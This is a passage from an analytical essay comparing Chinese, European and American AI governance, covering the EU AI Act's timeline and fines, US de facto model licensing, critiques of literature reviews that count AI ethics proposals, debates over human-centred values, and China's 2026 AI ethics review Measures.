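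It is hard to know whether this kind of oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) attributes the difficulty partly to a lack of standards that are easy to apply, and partly to how much good oversight depends on context. It is much harder for a company to prove that a tired employee would press a stop button on the two-hundredth case of the day than to prove that it has installed the button. Trials that insert known errors into an overseer's normal work and count how many the overseer catches would be better evidence than a written procedure.

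Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) lists maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, providers of general-purpose models also face fines of up to €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher. The Commission can demand access to one of the most advanced models for testing, or have it withdrawn from the market. But in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with companies. This approach is gentler than the fines suggest, and close to the exchange of information that Chinese advocates of agile governance need.

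### What applies in December 2026

The Act is only partly in operation. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the most important July amendment delays the high-risk rules.

| Part of the Act | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Original bans | Apply since 2 February 2025 |
| New bans on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Apply since 2 December 2026 |
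| Duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Apply since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency duties | Apply since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the burden of compliance was "heavier than expected" because the technical standards companies need to comply, and the national authorities that would supervise them, were late.

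The delay can have effects beyond the new deadlines because of how the Act treats older systems. If a company has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

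The amendments also made the Act stricter in one respect. Under the new bans, a provider can break the law even if it did not intend its system to produce intimate images of real people, so long as such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them, such as adding filters or training the model to refuse. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for that purpose. This is probably the Act's clearest example of making ethical product design an enforceable duty, because the provider is responsible for missing safeguards even when someone else misuses the system.

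### The American case

The best argument for the American approach is that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. The EU's experience supports this argument, since European lawmakers adopted requirements for high-risk AI systems in 2024 and then had to postpone them because the standards were not ready. Guidance is easier to revise than a statute, and courts can judge a product after seeing its effects.

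Competition with China is another motive. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, find that the second Trump administration avoids the word "safety", and quote Vice President JD Vance as saying, "The AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety." They also find considerable continuity between administrations. Controls on exporting advanced chips to China began under Trump in 2020, and the Biden administration expanded them four times. Both presidents also wanted the US to help set global standards.

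The main federal guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It divides an organisation's work on risk into four functions. "Govern" means setting policies and deciding who is responsible for what. "Map" means identifying where the organisation will use a system and whom it could harm. "Measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" means deciding which risks to treat first and acting on them. A developer and a hospital that buys its product can both use these steps. The Framework also treats transparency to users as a foundation for accountability. Siddiqui and colleagues find the same idea in Chinese standards.

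Companies are not legally required to follow the Framework. Some developers have their own safety frameworks for the most capable models, of the kind that Zhang and colleagues want China to require. These can be more specific than anything from NIST, but each developer can change its own.

Liability fills part of the gap. People harmed by a product can sue, and the risk of having to pay damages gives companies a reason to be careful without a regulator telling them how. This works best when the harm is visible and its cause is easy to trace, so it suits a driverless car crash better than the recruitment program that marks down older applicants. Liability is also weak against catastrophes, because no company could pay for the damage.

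In 2026 the US federal government became more involved in the release of AI models. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

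This weakens a contrast that Siddiqui and colleagues take from earlier research, in which the United States prohibits certain things and China licenses certain systems. It also weakens the claim that the American approach leaves companies free to experiment. Chinese providers can look up the risks they must test for, but *The Information* reported in early November that the US administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

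### Who has to act at each stage

The three stages fit both approaches loosely, since neither the EU nor the United States designed its rules around them.

| Stage | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Few duties under the Act until a system nears the market, then design requirements for high-risk systems and duties on general-purpose models | Voluntary NIST steps, companies' own safety frameworks, the threat of lawsuits, and early government access to top models |
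| Governance | The Commission and national authorities supervise, investigate and fine | NIST issues guidance, courts decide claims, and the Commerce Department can use export controls |
| Use | Deployers oversee, monitor and inform, while private users have no duties as deployers | The NIST steps are open to deployers too, and they can be sued, but the Framework addresses organisations and not consumers |

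European and American approaches differ most from the Chinese one in how they treat research and consumer use. China's ethics review can stop a research project before it leads to a product, which the AI Act generally cannot do. China's 2021 Ethical Norms also put duties on consumers. European and American policymakers concentrate on the organisations that make or deploy AI, so they mainly leave it to product designers to anticipate careless use. The AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to take "reasonably foreseeable misuse" into account.

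### Aims, approach and beneficiaries

For policy, Jiang relies most on the comparison in *Governing Artificial Intelligence in China and the European Union* by Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2021). They characterise China's strategy by its focus on innovation, with a more recent emphasis on "common prosperity", and the EU's by its protection of fundamental rights. Jiang groups their findings under aims, approach and beneficiaries.

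China and the EU both want to lead in AI, strengthen their economies, improve welfare and limit risks. In Jiang's summary, China's effort accelerated after the program AlphaGo beat champion Go players in 2016 and 2017, and the government sought an advantage in technology, the economy and defence. The EU was reacting to the spread of AI and its possible harms, and it left military decisions to its members. Jiang infers that the EU gives less attention to the economy than China does. This is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, whose first stated purpose is to improve the EU's internal market, and with the 2026 amendments, which were largely an attempt to make compliance cheaper.

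The contrast in approach is now the most outdated. Roberts and colleagues found that China took ad hoc measures to curb harms while the EU set ethical limits in advance, but they last revised their paper in September 2022, before China's 2023 rules on generative AI. China already requires a security assessment before release for some generative AI, whereas the EU's assessment of high-risk systems will not be compulsory until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, most providers of systems for the listed uses will assess their own products, and only biometric systems may need assessment by an outside body.

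Some differences between the Chinese and European approaches remain. The Chinese assessment covers political content and applies to generative AI, while the European one covers health, safety and fundamental rights and will apply to systems such as recruitment software. *Lessons From The World's Two Experiments In AI Governance* (O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan) also contrasts a single sweeping European law with a series of Chinese rules for particular kinds of algorithm. That contrast still holds because China has no general AI law.

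In *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, Du (2025) finds that binding legislation accounted for 37.9% of the Chinese material on regulatory approaches in policy documents from 2017 to 2024. Du concludes that China "overwhelmingly" emphasises binding legislation. That is too strong for a figure well under half, but the figure does count against the idea that China relies mainly on soft principles. Counting mentions cannot show whether anyone enforces the rules, and the American material includes a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded.

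Roberts and colleagues found that China put national competitiveness first and often discussed fairness in terms of "consumers", while the EU put individuals' rights first. This finding is less outdated, though Chinese rules on generative AI now cover discrimination and individual rights too. EU data protection law also has exceptions that let governments skip consent or notification for some state purposes. Roberts and colleagues found too little public involvement in oversight in both China and the EU.

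### Two objections from the Chinese side

Yang Jianjun and some other Chinese scholars object that strict rules hold the technology back. The EU has partly conceded this point by postponing its own requirements. The Act's defenders can reply that it leaves most research and most products alone, and that people will use AI more if they trust it. Wang Yi makes the same argument about trust in favor of a Chinese law.

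Neither side has good evidence yet. The high-risk rules have not taken effect, so any slowdown they have caused so far comes from companies preparing for them. A fair test would compare how soon the same recruitment or medical products reach customers in Europe, China and the United States, and how many faults are found in each place, before and after the rules take effect.

The other objection is that Europeans and Americans present their values as universal. Jiang, drawing on Cai and Yin, describes a Chinese ethics in which obligations come before rights and individual interests can yield to collective ones when necessary. On this view, a scheme built on individual rights is not neutral. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* gives the example of privacy, which means different things in France and China. Fung and Etienne also point out that AI "must be fair" under the European principles,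 while the Chinese principles call on developers to eliminate prejudice "as much as possible". The Chinese wording is more realistic, since nobody can remove every bias, but it is harder to enforce. Fung and Etienne regard the two sets of principles as complementary and recommend adopting both.

The disagreement over values may be fairly narrow. Siddiqui and colleagues coded 44 American and Chinese documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. They relied on their own judgement, did not formally measure how consistently they coded, and studied what governments and companies wrote rather than what they did. Still, the exception for privacy matches Fung and Etienne's example, so the objection is probably strongest there.

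European lawmakers can also reply that they claim no universal authority. The European Parliament and Council of the EU (2024) based the original Act on "Union values" and the EU's Charter. But the Act covers foreign providers that sell in the EU, and some whose systems run elsewhere but produce output for use in the EU. A Chinese company with European customers therefore has to respect European rights. China similarly requires European companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values".

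## Whether the two literatures differ when papers are counted

Individual papers can show that some Chinese scholars hold a view, but not how common it is. Two reviews have tried to measure that. Junhua Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, read 262 Chinese papers and recorded what each proposed. Jiang later adapted Zhu's approach to compare China with the EU, using a language model to classify 1,442 papers. Zhu's counts are more reliable but include no European comparison. Jiang's method has serious faults and does not test the five emphases.

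### Zhu's count of Chinese proposals

Zhu searched China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a large database of Chinese journals, for papers on "AI ethics" (人工智能伦理) from 2011 to 2020. The search covered only journals in the main Chinese citation index for the social sciences. It returned 328 papers, of which Zhu removed 66 as irrelevant. Of the 328 papers, 289 date from 2020, 36 from 2019 and only three from earlier years, so the results mostly reflect work published in 2020.

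Zhu read the papers line by line, highlighted the proposals in their original wording, and sorted them into nine categories. Proposals appeared in 166 of the 262 papers, usually two or three in each, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Proposal | What it covers | Papers | Share of the 166 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural reform | Ethics review committees, audits of algorithms, penalties for misuse, subsidies for responsible applications | 73 | 44% |
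| Legislation | New laws on AI | 69 | 42% |
| Value definition | Setting standards for the values AI should serve | 64 | 39% |
| Ethical principles | Non-binding principles for institutions | 52 | 31% |
| Accountability | Clearer responsibilities, above all for AI companies | 45 | 27% |
| Shared governance | A role for more groups, especially the public | 39 | 23% |
| Technical solutions | For example, blockchain records of how a system was developed | 39 | 23% |
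| Training | Ethics education for AI specialists, and explaining AI to the public | 37 | 22% |
| International cooperation | Working with other countries on the governance of AI | 23 | 14% |

International cooperation was proposed least often, which does not fit the picture of a literature centred on cooperation. Even if shared governance is counted as cooperation, since the Beijing Principles put both under "Harmony and Cooperation", at most 62 papers (37%) proposed either, fewer than proposed structural reform. Zhu finds "a shortage of proposals for conversation and cooperation mechanisms" and considers it particularly worrying given the tension between China and the United States.

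These scholars mostly wanted domestic institutions and laws. Zhu concludes that they prefer binding rules to weak ethical guidelines, since 69 papers proposed legislation and 52 proposed principles. I would not give that difference much weight, because the 64 papers on value definition also propose something softer than law. Most of those 64 papers argued that AI developers calculate consequences too much and care too little about values for their own sake. According to Zhu, they did not make clear how to balance the two or who should do it.

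The order of the table also depends on how Zhu drew the categories. Structural reform includes committees, audits, penalties and subsidies, and would rank lower if Zhu had split it up. The 14% share for international cooperation does not have this problem, but it could be too low because Zhu searched for "ethics" (伦理). Zhu acknowledges that some scholars write about the same concerns under "governance" (治理), and papers on international rules seem especially likely to use that word. Repeating the count with both terms would show whether the share is too low.

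Zhu took the categories from the papers, so the absence of some of the five emphases is informative. Neither open sharing nor long-term planning became a category, although 88 of the 262 papers raised concerns about AI as a threat to human agency, often in relation to future systems. Some scholars may still have proposed sharing or planning in passing, and Zhu may have filed those proposals under another heading. Human-centred values would probably fall under value definition, but so would many other values. Careful use has no category either. The training category includes familiarising the public with AI, but that is a task for educators more than for consumers.

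Zhu also counted the ethical guidelines that the papers cite and found that they cite European ones most often. Of the 110 papers that cite any guideline, 43 cite the EU's data protection regulation and 40 cite its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Only 21 cite China's national Governance Principles of 2019, fewer than the 37 that cite Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. These citations make it hard to treat the Chinese and European literatures as separate traditions. Zhu also finds that the scholars are less familiar with the Beijing Principles than with the national ones. This suggests that the Beijing Principles, whose wording is so close to the five emphases, were not a central text for Chinese scholars in 2020.

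A count of published papers can only include what authors choose to write and journals agree to print. In the papers' examples of unethical AI, Google appears 41 times, Facebook 32 and Microsoft 21, while ByteDance, the most-cited Chinese company, appears eight times. Zhu found very little about the government's own systems, such as facial recognition for surveillance. Zhu suggests that authors may be avoiding controversy or that journals may be filtering out criticism, but did not test either explanation. If either is right, proposals to restrain the state are probably more common among Chinese scholars than in the table.

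### How Jiang compared China with the EU

Jiang also used CNKI for the Chinese papers, adding a second word for ethics (道德) to the search. The EU papers are English-language articles by authors at EU institutions, taken from Web of Science, an international citation database. Both sets cover 2015 to 2024.

The searches found 2,339 Chinese papers and 879 European ones. To reduce the imbalance, Jiang kept all the Chinese science papers but, in most years, only the 30% of Chinese social science papers that CNKI ranked as most relevant. Jiang kept the European papers that were open access or available through the University of Helsinki. After a title check, 844 Chinese and 598 European papers remained. Because the selection rules differed, the Chinese set may contain more papers centrally about AI ethics.

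Jiang then gave each paper to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, with a list of 29 topics: 13 ethical issues, 11 proposals and five kinds of participant. Jiang asked the model whether the paper discussed each topic, yes or no. For each group of papers, Jiang divided the number of yes answers by the number of papers.

The eleven proposals fall roughly into three groups:

- **Rules and duties:** legislation, international cooperation, voluntary ethical standards, and corporate responsibility, by which Jiang means self-regulation.
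- **Building and running systems:** human oversight, ethical product design, technical solutions, and trustworthy and responsible use, which includes audits.
- **Knowledge:** public education, academic research, and algorithmic literacy, which means teaching people how algorithms work and affect them.

The list includes all three of the measures that Jiang had described as European additions, if "academic research" stands for research funding. It includes none of the five Chinese emphases, though its item on international cooperation covers part of "harmony and cooperation". Jiang had called for a larger dataset because close reading of a few papers could not establish such differences. The study could confirm a European emphasis but could not test most of the Chinese ones.

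The other review also counts papers that discuss a measure without recommending it, so a paper that argues against new legislation should get a yes for legislation. Zhu recorded only what scholars proposed, so the two reviews measure different things even where their categories have the same name.

### What Jiang found

| Comparison | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Most discussed proposals | Ethical and moral standards, trustworthy and responsible use | The same two |
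| Discussed more than in the other region | Legislation | Human oversight, ethical product design |
| Change from 2015–2019 to 2020–2024 | More on technical solutions | Less on legislation and corporate responsibility |
| Science papers compared with social science papers | More on technical solutions and international cooperation | More on technical solutions |
| Changes within disciplines | Social scientists write more about technical solutions, and science researchers more about ethical product design | The declines appear in both disciplines |

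Jiang shows the size of these differences only in charts and reports no tests of whether chance could explain them.

The agreement on the top-ranked measure is less significant than it looks, because Jiang found the papers by searching for "ethics" and most of them could be expected to discuss ethical standards. The search term may also explain why ethical standards rank first in Jiang's results, while legislation ranks above ethical principles in Zhu's. Jiang's conclusion that Chinese scholars rely more on "self-regulation" is hard to reconcile with the finding on legislation.

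The evidence for a Chinese emphasis is strongest for legislation. Zhu, using a different method from the other review, found calls for legislation in 42% of the papers that made proposals. But the two reviews draw on the same database and may share some papers, and Zhu's review cannot show whether European scholars propose legislation less often.

The finding about Chinese science researchers could explain part of Zhu's low figure for international cooperation, because only seven of Zhu's 262 papers had an author from the hard sciences. Jiang suggests that restrictions on technology transfer, such as American limits on chip exports, have made Chinese scientists keener on cooperation. That is plausible, but only 139 of Jiang's 844 papers are science papers. The EU papers also discuss international organisations more than the Chinese ones do, which is the opposite of what we would expect if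 an emphasis on cooperation were distinctively Chinese.

Jiang explains most of the regional differences by culture, particularly Chinese trust in government and European distrust of it. Jiang suggests that EU scholars write less about legislation and corporate responsibility because they have become aware of ethics washing. That could make them give up on voluntary corporate promises, but it doesn't explain why they write less about legislation. They should want more of it, since companies get away with empty promises when no law binds them. The EU was drafting and passing the AI Act in those years, so scholars may have seen less need to call for a law.

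### How often the model was right

To check the model, Jiang divided the papers into eight groups by region, discipline and period, and labelled ten from each by hand. One group contained only eight papers, which makes 78 in all. Jiang then scored the model's answers with a measure called F1, which combines two others. Precision is the share of the model's yes answers that are correct. Recall is the share of papers really discussing a topic that the model finds. The formula is:

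F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. For public education, Jiang reports a case with a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.14. The model found every paper that discussed the topic, but about six in seven of its yes answers were wrong, giving an F1 of 0.25.

Across the groups, public education averaged 0.29 and algorithmic literacy 0.26. Jiang sensibly left both out of the analysis, along with environmental harms at 0.15. Public education and algorithmic literacy were the closest proposals on the list to careful use by consumers, so the analysis doesn't cover that subject. They would have been weak evidence anyway, because a proposal for schools to teach children about algorithms gives the duty to the schools.

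The problem goes well beyond these topics. Scoring 29 topics in eight groups gives 232 scores, and Jiang reports that 72.8% of them passed a threshold of 0.65, which leaves 63 that failed. The three dropped topics can account for at most 24 of these, so at least 39 failing scores belong to topics that Jiang kept. One is the score for technical solutions in recent EU science papers (0.57), although Jiang reports that science researchers emphasise technical solutions.

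For common topics, passing the threshold also does not show that a model can tell which papers discuss the topic. If half the papers in a group discuss legislation, a model that labels every paper as discussing it, without reading any, has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.0. Its F1 is 0.67, so it passes.

Jiang thinks the prompt caused many of the false positives, because it did not limit the model to topics central to each paper's discussion of AI ethics. The prompt also listed the topics without defining them. A newer model with a better prompt would probably make fewer mistakes, but someone would have to label more than 78 papers to check this.

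### Why the calibration does not help

Jiang tried to correct for the model's errors before comparing the regions. For each topic in each group, Jiang calculated the share of hand-labelled papers that the model had got right. Jiang then counted each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and multiplied the model's answers for that topic and group by this share. Jiang converted results of at least 0.5 back to yes and the rest to no.

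The model might label 400 of the 568 Chinese social science papers from 2020 to 2024 as discussing legislation. If it classified seven of the ten hand-labelled papers correctly, each yes becomes 1 × 0.7 = 0.7, which is above 0.5, so all 400 are counted, including the wrongly labelled ones. If it classified only four correctly, each yes becomes 0.4 and none of the 400 are counted, so the share counted as discussing legislation falls from 70% to zero. A no stays at zero in either case, so the method never recovers a paper that the model missed.

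Within a group, the yes answers on a topic are therefore either all kept or all discarded, and a single hand-labelled paper can decide which. Five correct answers out of ten are enough to keep them all, although tossing a coin would do as well on average. This group holds two thirds of Jiang's Chinese papers, so if all the yes answers on a topic were discarded here, Chinese scholars would appear to neglect it. Jiang does not list the accuracy for each topic and group, so readers cannot tell whether this happened.

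A better correction would use the model's two kinds of error to estimate the true share. Suppose the model marks 70% of papers as discussing the topic. It correctly marks 90% of the papers that do discuss it, and wrongly marks 40% of those that do not. The true share is then (0.7 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4), or 60%. But this needs good estimates of both error rates, and ten papers per group are too few to provide them. Even for overall accuracy, seven right answers out of ten are compatible with a true figure between about 35% and 93%.

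### Comparing unlike sets of papers

The regional comparison would be unfair even with a perfect model, because the two sets contain different mixes of disciplines. Social science papers make up 84% of the Chinese set and 45% of the EU set.

This imbalance alone could produce a difference on legislation. If 60% of social science papers and 30% of science papers discussed it in both regions, the total would be 55% for China and 44% for the EU, a gap of 11 points between scholars who behave identically. The imbalance could also make product design look like a more common topic in the EU set, since it seems a natural subject for engineers. Jiang compares the disciplines within each region, but takes the headline regional findings from the combined totals.

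The evidence for changes over time is weaker still for the EU papers. Only 23 of them date from before 2020, eight of them in social science, so a single paper shifts a share by over four percentage points. A share near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The supposed decline in European interest in legislation could easily be due to chance.

The Chinese set has 151 papers from the earlier period, which is a firmer basis for comparison, though only 14 (9%) are science papers. That share later rose to 18%, which would increase the discussion of technical solutions even if nobody changed their mind. But this shift cannot fully explain the increase, since Jiang finds the same increase among Chinese social scientists alone.

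Jiang could make a cleaner comparison using only the 78 hand-labelled papers, 40 Chinese and 38 European, which are almost evenly divided between disciplines and periods. This would avoid both the model's errors and the uneven mix of disciplines and periods. With so few papers, it could detect only differences of more than about 20 percentage points, but a difference that large would be more believable than any result in the charts.

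### Newer counts

More recent reviews use larger or newer sets of papers, but none of them counts the five emphases. The most relevant, *基于CiteSpace的人工智能伦理风险研究进展* by Li Youhuan and Shou Songtao (2024), uses keyword-mapping software to compare Chinese and foreign research on the ethical risks of AI from 2014 to 2024 in CNKI and Web of Science. Li and Shou find that Chinese research concentrates more on ethics in education, ethical risk and governance, and foreign research more on medical ethics, mental health and applications. They also find that Chinese scholars have moved from technological development towards ethical norms and stress "human–machine symbiosis" (人机共生) and consensus on values.

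Symbiosis is close to harmony, so this gives some support for one of the five emphases. The support is fairly weak because keywords show a paper's topic, not what its authors recommend, and because "foreign" covers far more than the EU.

Sun and colleagues counted keywords in 1,502 papers on AI ethics from Web of Science, up to January 2024. Policy and legal regulation appears 104 times, fewer than care for the elderly at 123. The lower count for regulation probably reflects the choice of fields (computer science, philosophy, psychology and behavioural science, but not law) more than researchers' views of legislation. Sun and colleagues did not separate Chinese papers from foreign ones, so their figures cannot show whether the two differ.

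Li Jialu and Jiang Xiangdong (2026) also used Web of Science to identify the main themes of AI ethics research. For this comparison, the choice of database matters more than the date, because Chinese scholars publish much of what they write for each other in Chinese-language journals. A study that leaves out CNKI will miss most of that work.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) uses a language model to analyse the full texts of 3,555 papers, half from AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety research. The annotated papers and the code are public, so readers can check the classifications. The paper compares research communities rather than countries, but the same method would work for China and the EU.

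### A study that would test the five emphases

A direct test would need a codebook with a separate entry for each emphasis and, for comparison, the three European additions. Coders would mark a proposal only when the author recommends it, and would record who is supposed to act. Siddiqui and colleagues coded passages rather than whole documents when they compared American and Chinese policy texts. Coding passages here too would let other researchers check each coding decision against the wording.

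The entries would have to deal with ambiguities that the summary passes over:

- **Human-centred values:** whether AI should serve individuals, society or humanity.
- **Open sharing:** whether the author wants to share models and data, or only the benefits of AI.
- **Harmony and cooperation:** whether the author proposes a specific form of cooperation or only uses the word "harmony".
- **Long-term planning:** whether the author proposes research or planning for more advanced AI, or only worries about it.
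- **Careful use:** whether the duty falls on the consumer or on somebody who should inform the consumer.

The papers should come from the same years and disciplines in each region, and the search should include "governance" as well as "ethics". The comparison should also account for language, because Jiang compared Chinese scholars writing in Chinese, mainly for domestic readers, with EU scholars writing in English for an international audience. Adding English-language papers by scholars in China would show how much of any difference comes from the audience. Adding papers in French, German and other European languages would do the same for the EU scholars.

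Two people who read both languages should code each paper independently and report how often they agree. Neither Zhu nor Jiang reports an agreement rate. The coders could also work from translations with country and institution names removed, so they are less likely to find what they expect.

If 20% of European papers and 30% of Chinese papers recommended careful use, the study would need about 300 papers from each region to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Zhu coded 262 papers for a single article, so a small team could realistically code 600. The researchers could then use a language model to extend the count to thousands of papers, if they first tested it on several hundred hand-coded ones.

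Jiang's summary would be right if Chinese scholars recommended all five measures clearly more often than Europeans in the same discipline and period. I suspect a comparison would show this difference for one or two of the measures but not for open sharing, since it did not become a category in Zhu's count.

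## Human-centred values in research and development

Almost everyone who builds AI would agree that it should serve people. But the principle that AI should be "human-centred" (以人为本) constrains a developer only when somebody decides which people and which of their interests count, and somebody else has the power to check. Chinese authors still disagree about the values, but China has had an official procedure for checking them since April 2026.

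### Individual rights and common interests

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* state under "For Humanity" that developers should respect privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights, all of which are familiar in European law. But the principle does not rank these values against "the overall interests of mankind", so developers cannot tell from it what to do when those interests conflict with one person's freedom.

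The national texts place more emphasis on common interests. In DigiChina's translation, the 2019 Governance Principles start from the "common well-being of humanity" and mention societal security just before human rights. In the 2021 Ethical Norms, the paragraph that opens with 以人为本 then puts the public interest first.

MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a June 2021 report from a Berlin institute that studies China, interprets this language harshly. It argues that "societal security" means stability and puts collective well-being, as the Communist Party defines it, above individual freedoms. The party-state also claims to be the only legitimate representative of the collective. On that view, AI surveillance of Uighurs in Xinjiang does not contradict human-centred AI, because the party presents it as protection for the majority. This is a critic's interpretation, but it fits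 the data protection rules that MERICS describes, which restrict companies but barely limit the government's use of citizens' data for policing.

The difference would matter when a user asks a chatbot to help write and circulate a petition against a chemical plant. A developer who starts from individual rights, as EU law does, would see the user as exercising freedom of expression and would need a good reason to refuse. One who starts from social stability would see the chatbot's ability to mobilise people as itself a risk to control.

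Chinese scholars also care about individuals. Privacy was the most common concern in the papers that Zhu reviewed (99 of 262), followed by equality (95). Another 49 papers raised problems that Zhu classed under freedom, but very few used the word "freedom" (自由). These papers discussed "information cocoons" that narrow what people see, and they treated surveillance as a privacy problem. The papers on equality discussed monopolies and unequal access to technology more than sexism or racism.

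The Chinese public has also objected to how companies treat personal data. According to MERICS, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, met intense opposition online in 2018 after saying that Chinese people were more willing to trade privacy for convenience. In a 2019 survey, over 70% of respondents worried about privacy violations from facial recognition. One visitor sued a Hangzhou wildlife park over its face-scanning gates and won. A collective reading of "human-centred" therefore still allows strong individual claims against companies, and mainly weakens claims against the state.

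### The dispute over human-centrism

Some Chinese thinkers object that AI ethics pays too much attention to humans, whether as individuals or as a group.

Defenders of human-centrism want people to stay in charge. The AI industry's 2019 Joint Pledge, in DigiChina's translation, commits its signatories to prevent AI from "weakening and replacing humanity's position". The same worry appears throughout the 88 papers on human agency in Zhu's sample, which discuss, for example, whether an artificial general intelligence could count as a moral agent. One good argument for human-centrism is that if a driverless car that kills someone counts as a moral agent, its manufacturer can avoid responsibility by blaming the car.

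Zeng Yi, who led the drafting of the Beijing Principles, calls human-centred principles "somewhat short-sighted" in an interview that Zhu quotes. Zeng argues that such principles describe humanity's relation to nature badly and would be inappropriate if future AI systems became conscious or became moral agents. Zeng also thinks that humans will have to change to live alongside AI. In the 2020 slides *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, Zeng contrasts "human centric" visions of AI with "ecology/cosmos centric" ones and includes "Harmonious AI" among the schools of thought. The Beijing Principles contain some of both, since "For Humanity" appears alongside a call for "Optimizing Symbiosis".

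*Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, by Song Bing, argues that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not put humans at the top of the universe. Song directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center, which brings philosophers together to discuss new technology. Confucians and Daoists, Song writes, inherited from the *I Ching* a picture of heaven, earth and man as parts of one order, in which people flourish by following nature's laws. Buddhists teach the equality of all sentient beings. Song thinks this outlook is probably one reason there has been less panic about AI in China than in the West, though another is that many Chinese philosophers doubt that machines will surpass human intelligence.

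Song concedes that a human-centred outlook is still prevalent in rapidly industrialising China, so the traditions are a poor guide to what Chinese developers do now. The philosophers the Center consulted did take the question seriously. *Context and Inquiry*, the introduction to an English collection of their essays, lists what human values, "if any", AI should learn among the questions they were asked.

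The dispute is partly about words. 以人为本 usually means putting people before profit, growth or technology for its own sake. Song rejects anthropocentrism, which ranks humans above the rest of nature and has a separate Chinese term (人类中心主义). A developer can consistently accept 以人为本 and reject anthropocentrism.

The views still lead to different design choices, for example in a companion robot for an older person. A human-centrist would build it as a tool and check that its owner does not see fewer people as a result, a risk that Zhu and colleagues also raise. Many Confucians would be warier because, as Song explains, care for the old is a family duty at the foundation of their ethics. Under Zeng's approach, developers would also consider the robot's effects on the environment and how to treat a later version that might have a mind. Song would want the developers to examine their own motives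 first, and thinks respect for natural ways of life sometimes requires holding AI back, which could mean not building the robot.

Zeng and the human-centrists would probably agree on most features of present systems. In an interview on the Chinese Academy of Sciences website, Zeng expects AI to remain a tool in the short term and perhaps become a "quasi-member" of society in the long run. The serious conflict would be over switching AI off. The 2021 Norms give people the right to suspend an AI system at any time, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as a member of society.

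### The 2026 ethics review Measures

Ten Chinese departments have turned some of these values into a procedure in their trial Measures for AI ethics review. The industry ministry announced the Measures, dated 20 March 2026, on 3 April. It is responsible for ethics governance in AI, while the science ministry coordinates ethics supervision across all fields of science. The other eight departments include the Cyberspace Administration, the central bank and the health commission. The Measures cover AI research and development in China that could raise ethical problems for people's dignity or health, public order, the environment or sustainable development.

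China's new rules on AI ethics review build on general rules from 2023, available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), and who needs an ethics committee depends on both. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), an English translation and commentary, concludes that every university, research institution and company developing AI must set one up. That seems too broad, because the 2026 article refers back to the 2023 rules, which make a committee compulsory only for organisations whose AI research involves "sensitive" ethical areas, without defining "sensitive". Organisations with no committee, or an inadequate one, can commission a review from an outside service centre.

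A committee needs at least seven members, including specialists in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, as well as people of different genders and someone from outside the organisation. Five must attend a meeting, and two thirds of those present must support a decision.

The person in charge of a project submits three things:

- a plan that covers its purpose, funding, algorithms, data sources, testing methods, intended products and expected users
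- an assessment of its ethical risks, with plans for monitoring, prevention and emergencies
- a signed commitment to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity

The committee then has 30 days from accepting the application to decide, with extensions for complex cases. It can approve the project, require changes and a second review, or refuse. Geopolitechs translates the second option as "approval after modification", which is more lenient than the Chinese (修改后再审, "revise, then review again"). Applicants who disagree with the decision have three working days to appeal. If the appeal has good grounds, the committee must decide again within seven working days. Two members can review a low-risk project under a simplified procedure, but any doubt or disagreement sends it to a full meeting.

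After approving a project, the committee normally reviews it again at least every 12 months, and it can suspend or end the project if the risks change.

Three kinds of project also need a second review by outside experts:

- human–machine integration systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes
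- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health

For listed projects, the provincial authorities or a central ministry convene a panel of at least five experts, who have 30 days to examine the committee's preliminary opinion. Members of the committee that reviewed a project cannot sit on its panel. Under the 2023 rules, the panel must also consider the "actual situation" of China's scientific development, which could favour approving a project of national importance. Listed projects are then checked at least every six months.

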